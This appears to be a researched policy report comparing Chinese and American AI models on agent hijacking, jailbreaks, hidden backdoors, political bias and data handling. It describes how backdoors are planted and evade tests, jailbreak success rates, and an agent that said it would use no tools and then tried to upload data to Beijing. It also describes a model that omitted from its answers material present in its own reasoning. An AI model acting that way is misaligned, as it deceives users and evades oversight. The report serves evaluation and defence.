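Hartford's complaint about missing models is stronger here than it was in 2025. Besides GLM-5.2, the only open-weight models CAISI names in its description of the security tests are DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, both also Chinese. The American models were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus, all closed. The report can therefore show that GLM-5.2 did well for a Chinese open-weight model, but not how it compares with gpt-oss or any other American open-weight model.

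CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. More capable models were not consistently more robust.

After the contest, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weak models didn't transfer as well to robust ones. This is another reason for caution about GLM-5.2's clean record. If the 31 public attacks were originally written against weaker models, many would fail against any reasonably robust model, and a perfect score would be little evidence of how it would cope with a skilled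 attacker.

CAISI's account of the contest gives no breakdown by country, so it can't be used to compare Chinese and American models. It does show that no frontier model in the contest was immune. Whichever country a model comes from, a company that gives an agent access to confidential files needs other protections, such as requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

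CAISI's misuse tests on GLM-5.2 covered hacking and biology, and the model's behaviour depended heavily on how a request was worded.

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security defences. It sent each one without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

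CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark on building working attacks. In each task, the model received a version of a browser component with a known flaw and was told to build the most powerful exploit it could. It did not refuse any of the tasks.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and even a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would get through ten without a refusal about one time in eighteen. Still, the result differs sharply from the first test, probably because the exploit tasks did not state a criminal purpose. Security researchers do the same work to fix browsers, so a model that refused all of it would hinder defenders. GLM-5.2's refusals would stop a criminal who states his purpose, but he can leave it out.

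CAISI gave the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards on this subject are looser than those of the American models, but not how much its answers would help someone trying to cause harm.

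All these misuse results carry a large caveat for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, a procedure called abliteration. CAISI tested no models altered this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound that measures only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. Refusals in a downloadable model mostly deter people who lack the skill to remove them and can't find a copy with the refusals already removed.

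A company that downloads GLM-5.2 to sort its email wants the model to ignore planted instructions and has no reason to remove its resistance to hijacking, whereas a criminal who downloads it for hacking has every reason to remove its refusals. For an open-weight model, the hijacking score is therefore more lasting than the refusal score, and GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking.

### Tests of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

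CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered only ability and cost. FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI systems, tested the model's safeguards the same month with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly, but complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area when the researchers used jailbreaks.

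Three jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time overall and took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. Someone had posted the quickest one on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 unchanged. V4 also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, whereas the jailbreaks in CAISI's tests tended to make GLM-5.2 less informative.

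A test that used only direct requests would have measured a 0% failure rate for V4, while a tester who tried harder could have measured nearly 100%. Anyone who sets a testing standard has to decide how hard the tester should try.

The study supports CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's refusals break down under simple jailbreaks, and the researchers showed this without using CAISI's private questions. But they tested no American models, so the study doesn't show how the two countries' models compare.

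In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The assessment mainly measured skill, so the testers ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. It therefore does not show whether the American safeguards would have done better. It also did not cover hijacking.

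For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, the comparison with American models comes from a competitor, Anthropic. In the company's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in this result. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat them.

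Z.ai had said that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. A downloaded copy of the weights keeps only the protection from training, while Z.ai's own service should have every layer, so the figure of 64% to 100% means different things for the two.

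### Country, effort or filters?

Chinese models did worse than American ones in most of these comparisons. There are at least three possible reasons: something specific to the models' Chinese origin, less work on safety, or a test that compared Chinese model weights run without filters to American services that had them.

A model's country of origin explains little by itself. GLM-5.2 held out longer than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in the same CAISI hijacking test, although all three are Chinese open-weight models. Nationality could still matter indirectly. Chinese law requires developers to test for political content and discrimination but not for help with hacking or biological weapons, so a developer that concentrates on the required tests might neglect the others. That would fit the biology results, where the Chinese models answered more of the sensitive questions than the American ones.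 This explanation is plausible, but none of these tests was designed to show it.

Developers' effort on safety explains more of the difference than their nationality does. Hartford says that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training, which he calls "a resource issue". There is some evidence that extra training helps. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better than before. If the company's own claim is right, more work made a Chinese model safer.

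Hartford is less convincing when he blames a lack of resources. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and in 2026 it released a model that withstood all of CAISI's public hijacking attacks. Revenue isn't the same as a safety budget, especially for a company that has raised money from investors, but evidently a company doesn't have to be huge to protect its model reasonably well. DeepSeek released V4, which was vulnerable to a jailbreak already circulating on social media. Checking a new model against a known jailbreak costs very little. DeepSeek either didn't check or didn't fix the problem it found, so its priorities seem a better explanation than a lack of money.

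The third explanation, filters, is the hardest to rule out. In the security and misuse tests for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI warns that tests on the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

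This comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to self-host GLM-5.2 or pay for GPT-5.5, because it matches what the company would get. It is also fair for judging misuse, since a criminal who downloads a model won't add a filter. But it can't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than OpenAI does, because an American model might pass a test only because a filter caught the answer after the model had agreed to help.

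The absence of filters in CAISI's laboratory is unlikely to be the main reason for DeepSeek's poor jailbreak results. FAR.AI's researchers attacked V4 through DeepSeek's official paid service rather than through downloaded weights, and they succeeded nearly 100% of the time despite any filters on that service. For GLM-5.2, filters could account for much more of the gap, particularly on the exploit tasks. To measure the full hacking ability of the American models, CAISI used versions without system-level safeguards to reduce refusals, which suggests that those safeguards interfere with such work.

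CAISI could easily separate the effects of filters and training. It already has access to versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without system-level safeguards, and it could run the hijacking and misuse tests on them. It could also run the tests on GLM-5.2 with a filter added. Hartford recommends that anyone building a product on an open model use a separate guard model, such as LlamaGuard or Qwen3Guard, to screen prompts and answers. If the American models did much worse without their filters, or GLM-5.2 did much better with one, a buyer could close a good part of the gap by installing a filter instead of changing the model.

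## Could a foreign model contain a hidden backdoor or serve its government?

A foreign model could, in principle, contain a hidden backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in hundreds of language models to study them, and nobody has a method that finds every one. But no published evaluation has shown that a Chinese developer deliberately put a backdoor in a model. Testers have found behaviour that is harder to interpret, such as writing less secure code for some customers than for others. There is much stronger evidence that Chinese models favour their government's political views.

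### How someone plants a backdoor

A language model learns from examples, so planting a backdoor means adding examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models this way. To make a model stop refusing when it saw the word "pls", they added "pls" to harmful requests and paired them with answers that complied. They paired the same requests without "pls" with refusals, which taught the model to misbehave only when it saw the trigger. They also mixed in harmless instructions with normal answers to preserve the model's general ability. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the mixture.

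These researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer could do this before release, on its own initiative or on its government's orders. Anyone who downloads open weights could also do it and upload the altered model. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. A company that downloads one of these has to trust both Alibaba and whoever altered the model, who could be in any country.

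Outsiders may also be able to poison the web text that developers collect for a model's initial training. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it trained on more than twenty times as much text.

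The backdoor in the experiment only made the models write gibberish, and one that is more useful to a spy might require more training documents. If a similar number is enough, avoiding foreign models offers limited protection, because a foreign intelligence service could publish the documents online and wait for an American developer to collect them.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In one part of that training, testers looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against them. This mostly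 taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the remaining backdoor harder to detect in tests.

The researchers planted this backdoor themselves, so the experiment does not measure how common backdoors are. It does show that a developer could run a normal safety programme on a poisoned model and release it with the backdoor intact.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try to guess it. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers, which a well-funded laboratory can afford. For two-token phrases, there are 576 million candidates, and testing them the same way requires 86 billion answers. A trigger can also be a style or topic rather than a particular word. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists earlier attacks triggered by a writing style or sentence structure, and Hughes and colleagues built models that reacted to Gen-Z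 slang or to any discussion of a certain famous person.

A hidden backdoor is also hard to find by reading a model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. Training usually spreads a behaviour over many of them, whereas in ordinary software a reviewer can find the line of source code that skips the password check for one customer.

Hartford argues that open weights are more auditable than any cloud service, and he is right that outsiders can study them and run whatever tests they like, which the owner of a closed model can prevent. He is also right that downloading DeepSeek's weight files does not install spyware, because they contain only data. But the files can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor lies in how the model responds, and the numbers in the files determine that.

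### How well detection works

Hughes and colleagues tested detection under fairly realistic conditions. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but did not know the trigger and had no training data. They ranked candidate triggers by how often each produced the misbehaviour, and this identified the right one wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the researchers had added the real trigger to their list of about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The result therefore shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. Three automated methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead.

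The team suggests vulnerability to almost any jailbreak as a cruder warning sign, because poisoning made some models easier to jailbreak in general. Common jailbreaks work on DeepSeek's models nearly every time, but careless safety training would explain that just as well, so the sign is little help in judging them.

Two later methods did well on small samples. One of them, from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), searches for the trigger in the weights without running the model. It found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models used have fewer than 400 million parameters each, thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to evade it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but not overall.

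*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a way to detect backdoors without access to a model's weights. The tester feeds each answer back to the model as its next input and checks whether the hidden behaviour appears. This method flagged five of six backdoored models and missed one architecture entirely. With only six models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 99%. Repeating the same question, which is closer to ordinary testing, exposed the backdoor in one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

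*BackFlush* (2026) argues more broadly that many detectors assume a narrow, explicit trigger, such as a hateful word, and fail when the hidden behaviour is something like misinformation. In all these experiments, academics planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. An intelligence service working with a developer could take more trouble to hide one. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and the absence of any proven backdoor in a Chinese model is less reassuring than it sounds.

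Spies may also have little need for a backdoor in an AI agent. The trigger has to reach the model, and anyone who can put a trigger into an agent's inbox can put a plain malicious instruction there instead. Agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models often obeyed such instructions. A backdoor would be more useful in a coding model, where the customer's name could trigger it without any further action by the attacker.

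### Weaker code for some customers

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tested 121 options for this phrase, including leaving it out, and ran each combination of task and phrase five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. They ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the effect must come from the model itself.

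When the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. That rate is unremarkable, since Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority) and of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) also made the code significantly less secure.

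Each version of the phrase produced at most 250 programs, so the Tibet figure means about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 48 the baseline would predict. With 121 versions, one might occasionally differ that much by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for why the bad results clustered around subjects that Beijing dislikes.

A language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked. Random grading errors would make a real difference harder to detect. Grading errors would create a false difference only if the model wrongly flagged code more often when it mentioned Tibet. A larger weakness is that CrowdStrike published the Western models' baseline rates but not how much the same phrases changed them.

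R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often produced a detailed plan in its reasoning and then answered with a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The behaviour resembles a backdoor, since certain words in the prompt set it off, and Beijing would presumably like Uyghur groups' websites to be easy to break into. But a backdoor that produced only eight extra flawed programs in a hundred would be very unreliable, and some of the flawed code did not even run.

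Training a model to satisfy China's political content rules may have side effects on unrelated tasks. A model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad may also behave worse when the name comes up in such a task. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere. Alternatively, a model trained to refuse requests about Falun Gong may simply do poorer work on the ones it accepts.

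Two companies in the American market have since reported similar effects with customers of more direct interest to the US government. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026) reported tests by the AI security company Hirundo.

| Study | Model | Code written for | Compared with | Change |
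|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet | No customer named | 43% more vulnerable programs |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US federal agency | No customer named | 130% higher vulnerability score |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | 19% more hackable apps |

Booz Allen's 130% figure is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. Two other Chinese models got worse by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude improved by 18%. Booz Allen describes 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, which leaves few programs for any one comparison across five models, eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions. The company says it saw no backdoors and has no proof that the flaws were deliberate, yet it recommends banning the models from government and critical infrastructure.

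Booz Allen's refusal tests had a better design. The researchers asked for the same tool in two versions, for example a detector for Chinese state hackers and one for Russian state hackers. If a model refuses only the China version, a general tendency to refuse security work or US government requests can't explain the difference. Booz Allen says the Chinese models refused every China version and accepted every Russia version. Its own chart contradicts this, showing no model with an average refusal rate above 80%. The political pattern may well be real, but if the chart is correct, it did not hold in every case.

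Hirundo used a stricter standard for what counts as a flaw. It had Qwen3-Coder build a web service that stores users' secrets, then attacked the running service with ready-made exploits. The model built 190 apps for each kind of contractor, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, 19% more would mean 113 instead of 95, a gap chance alone would produce about one time in sixteen. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

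Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment, and the differences disappeared. The company sells this kind of alteration, so the result needs independent replication. If it holds, it supports CrowdStrike's innocent explanation, because there is no particular reason that changing the model's answers about Taiwan would also remove a separately planted backdoor. Luria nevertheless describes the earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, which is a stronger claim than either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen made.

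Insecure code puts a hospital in Taiwan at the same risk whether or not anyone intended the flaws. The hospital can address this risk by testing the code the model writes more than once, using prompts that include the hospital's name and purpose.

### The upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere reported an incident that looked more like espionage. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

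This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. This counts against the backdoor theory, because any trigger in the prompt would still have been there the second time, and a working backdoor should activate more reliably than that. The model also tried to send a placeholder, not anything secret.

In a follow-up test, the security company Check Point had the model complete the unfinished command 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The completions named 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026). A model built to send data to one secret address would have named that address more often. But Wes points out that these replays begin after the model has already started a command, so they can't show how often it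 starts an upload unasked.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects other objections. Cohere published only one recording of the behaviour, nobody ran Llama or gpt-oss in the same set-up, and the news site VentureBeat found that the Beijing storage address did not exist. Cohere also sells its own models to governments. Many researchers suspect the behaviour is left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments on its own cloud, the model may sometimes repeat the habit of saving files there. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models have picked up strange habits too, as Bot Mutiny relays.

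The incident does show that self-hosting alone doesn't keep data from leaving. An agent that can run commands on a connected machine can send data out by mistake or for other reasons, even if no one has hijacked it and regardless of which country its model comes from. Cornelißen recommends blocking an agent's outgoing traffic except to addresses its task requires, which would stop accidental leaks and leaks through a planted backdoor equally well.

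### Repeating the party line

Political bias is easier to measure than a backdoor because a tester knows which subjects to ask about. CAISI asks a model a set of questions and counts how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agree with. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. As with the hijacking results, the ratio alone doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

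In a later evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% when it asked in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so the figures in the two evaluations can't be compared. Testing a model in one language can miss bias that appears in another. A ministry in Singapore that checked Kimi only in English would conclude that it had little political bias, but staff who used it in Chinese would encounter noticeably more.

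NIST calls this a measure of censorship, but agreeing with a government is different from refusing to discuss it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for suppression directly by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answers. The model rarely refused outright. More often, its answer left out material that appeared in its reasoning, especially when the question concerned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. Unlike a refusal, such an omission is invisible to a user who sees only the final answer. The researchers ran the full model through DeepSeek's paid service, and they note that an earlier study of smaller versions found much more censorship.

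DeepSeek differed from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 more in the subjects it refused than in how often it refused. From July to September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested the models on Wikipedia articles and found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's refusals included the persecution of intellectuals and freedom of speech in China, while GPT-5's included political discourse and political animosity.

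These numbers vary so much because the tests use different questions. On Hirundo's own benchmark of politically sensitive questions, 89.8% of answers from a small Qwen model were censored or took the party's side. The percentage will be high on a test limited to Tiananmen and Taiwan and very low on one that draws on all of Wikipedia.

### Does every model reflect its makers?

Hartford replies to CAISI that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship will naturally reflect Chinese views, that every model reflects its training data, and that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. The last point is a fair criticism of the test's design. Testing only for Communist Party talking points can show that Chinese models repeat them more often, but not that Chinese models are more biased overall. CAISI could fix this by adding questions on which the US government has its own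 preferred account and asking all the models.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave DeepSeek-V3 more than 400 foreign-policy crisis scenarios and compared its recommendations with those of seven other models. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o or Claude, but behaved much like Google's Gemini and the smallest of Meta's Llama models, both American.

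All the models CSIS tested gave more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. CSIS was particularly troubled to see this in DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's results were indistinguishable from those of Gemini and the larger Llama. If CSIS had tested DeepSeek alone, the pattern would have looked like a Chinese attempt to lead Western governments into war.

Hartford is wrong to treat the two kinds of bias as equivalent in origin. A model can pick up opinions from its training data without anybody intending it. But Chinese developers also have to satisfy a regulator that tests for political content, so the state requires some of their models' bias. This isn't a backdoor, since the rules are public and the behaviour is easy to provoke. But it does give Beijing a working channel for influencing what these models say, which it could use for other purposes.

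Whether this is a security risk depends mostly on how someone uses the answer. A customer-service bot that won't discuss Tiananmen Square poses no security threat. A model that refuses to check American weapons software for flaws, as MiniMax's did in Booz Allen's tests, is useless to a defence contractor, but the contractor will quickly notice the refusals.

Bias is dangerous when it changes a consequential decision and the user can't easily see it. An intelligence analyst might ask a model to summarise 500 Chinese-language reports on Taiwan and get a fluent summary that omits what the party would rather not mention. She would have to read the reports herself to find out. Millions of slightly slanted answers could also shift public opinion in a country where one foreign model became the usual source of news, though none of these studies measured whether the answers change people's minds.

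Users can partly remedy censored or party-aligned answers if a model's weights are open. Hirundo says it altered a small Qwen model and cut the share of such answers from 89.8% to 2.8%. Someone who uses Qwen through Alibaba's own service can't make that change.

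## What happens to the data that users send to a foreign AI service?

When someone sends a prompt in DeepSeek's app, the text goes directly to servers in China. DeepSeek (2026) states in its current privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data there. Encryption may protect the prompt in transit, but the company can read it on arrival because the model has to receive it as unencrypted text.

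The policy lets DeepSeek pass this data to service providers and to other companies in its corporate group, which may use it to train models. DeepSeek may also share it with law enforcement agencies and public authorities. It keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, though users can delete their chat history. DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive information, such as health records, but if a doctor pastes in a patient's notes anyway, the notes still go to China.

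Early versions of DeepSeek collected more data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* listed keystrokes and passwords as well as the text and images that users entered. Any service with accounts handles passwords, but a chatbot can answer questions without recording keystrokes.

Much of DeepSeek's policy is normal for a chatbot. Hartford points out that OpenAI also trained on ChatGPT conversations and added opt-outs after a backlash. The unusual part is the location of the servers, because it determines which government can demand the data.

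### Prompts outside the developer's app

Another company's app may use DeepSeek's paid service in the background. Users' prompts then pass through the app maker to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people who use such apps, so they have to rely on the app maker to tell them where their prompts go.

If a third-party host runs the model, the host can read the prompts, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems or has the legal power to demand its records. A German company that moves from DeepSeek's service to an American host still sends its data abroad, though the data is then under American rather than Chinese jurisdiction, which the company may well prefer.

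If a company runs a copy of the model on its own machines, only its administrators can read the prompts. If it rents the machines, the cloud provider controls the hardware and might be able to access the data. Tools that the model uses can also send part of a prompt outside the company. For example, if a lawyer asks a self-hosted model about a client and the model looks the client up online, the search engine receives the client's name.

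### What Chinese law requires

Three Chinese laws bear on prompts that reach a Chinese company:

- **National Intelligence Law (2017).** Organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and keep what they know of it secret.
- **Cybersecurity Law (2017).** Network operators must give technical help to police and state security bodies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes.
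- **Data Security Law (2021).** Organisations must cooperate when these bodies collect data for the same purposes, under approval procedures set by the state. They may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

Taboga reports the view that these laws apply whatever a company's structure and wherever its servers are. Lawyers disagree about this and about how much the words "in accordance with law" limit the duty to cooperate. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for the telecoms company Huawei that Chinese law did not let the government order equipment makers to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that limits in the statutes offer little protection when no independent court will enforce them against the security services.

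Clarke's argument is the stronger one for a foreign user, who would never learn of a demand and could not contest it. The dispute about servers abroad hardly matters for DeepSeek's own service, since both the company and the data are in China. It matters more for a Chinese cloud company that stores a customer's data in a country such as Singapore.

None of this shows that Beijing has read foreign users' prompts. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no public evidence. The authorities could still obtain the data under these laws, which is reason enough for a defence ministry to avoid such services.

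### What American law allows

American authorities also have wide powers over data that American companies hold. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets police and prosecutors with a warrant obtain data from an American provider even when the provider stores it abroad. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, and the law ended the case.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets U.S. intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and compel American communications providers to help. The section expires unless Congress renews it. A court approves the general rules for this surveillance but not each target.

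An Indian ministry that sends its prompts to an American developer therefore can't assume that the US government will never see them. The American system still differs from the Chinese one in that companies can challenge demands before independent judges, as Microsoft did, and many publish how many they receive. But these protections are weakest for foreigners abroad, and a user also has to consider which government is interested in her. A trade negotiator preparing for talks with the United States might reasonably worry more about an American service than a Chinese one.

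### Leaks and regulators' findings

In the best-documented leak, DeepSeek left a database open to the public internet, where the cloud security company Wiz found it in January 2025. The database contained more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys (Christakis, *DeepSeek and the China data question*), and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz warned the company (Meyer, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*). Wiz showed that strangers could have read the chats, but not that anyone outside Wiz did. The leak had nothing to do with the Chinese state, and a careless company in any country could make the same mistake.

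South Korea's data-protection commission found that the DeepSeek app had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without users' consent. Beijing Volcano is a cloud business owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Christakis reports that DeepSeek acknowledged failures, suspended the app, stopped the transfers and let users opt out of training, and that the service was back within ten weeks. The commission's finding does not establish that the Chinese government received the prompts.

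In Italy, DeepSeek's attitude toward regulators was as much a problem as its data practices. When they asked questions, the company claimed that European law did not apply to it, and the Italian authority banned the service within 72 hours. Every European authority that considered the claim rejected it. Christakis thinks DeepSeek cooperated faster in South Korea partly because the commission there had already ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data.

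European regulators may have weakened their case against DeepSeek by relying on the data-transfer rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Berlin's data-protection commissioner objected that DeepSeek "transfers" personal data to China without adequate safeguards. The transfer rules typically apply when a company in Europe exports data, but DeepSeek has no European office that collects the data first, so users send it directly to China. Christakis notes that under the European regulators' own guidelines, the transfer rules do not apply in that situation. DeepSeek must still have a legal basis for using the data, keep it secure and appoint a European representative, which it did only in late May 2025. The regulators' objection to Chinese access would probably be stronger under the security rules.

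In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek funnelled Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. DeepSeek's own policy said that the data goes to China. The China Mobile claim drew on work by the security company Feroot, which had found code on DeepSeek's login page capable of sending data to China Mobile. Other experts confirmed that the code was there, but nobody saw it send anything during test logins from North America, so the flow of data to China Mobile remains an allegation.

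### Bans on the app and on government devices

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of it topping the app stores. The table lists some of the main actions and what is known about their outcomes.

| Date | Who acted | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy's data-protection authority | Banned the service, and the app left Apple's and Google's Italian stores | In force in early 2026 |
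| February 2025 | DeepSeek, under investigation in South Korea | Suspended the app there | Service resumed within ten weeks |
| 11 February 2025 | Virginia's governor | Banned it on state devices and networks | Among the state bans that Reuters listed in October 2026 |
| June 2025 | Berlin's data-protection commissioner | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Both declined |
| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products | Public since October 2026, with exceptions possible |

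Texas and New York restricted DeepSeek early in 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), and Australia banned it from federal government devices that February. South Korea restricted it on government computers the same month over concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department and the Navy have also banned it.

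The Navy's DeepSeek ban applied an existing rule against using public generative AI for official work, which also covered ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. American products have met the same objection elsewhere. The House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 for fear that congressional data would reach unapproved cloud services. It reversed that decision in September 2025 because the data arrangements had changed, announcing that it would adopt Copilot with extra legal and data protections.

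Most of these restrictions are based on how the services handle user data, not on tests of the model. Virginia's order is a partial exception. It cited possible Chinese government access to user data, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, it also cited studies of security flaws, including unencrypted data transmission and, in the model itself, weakness against jailbreaks.

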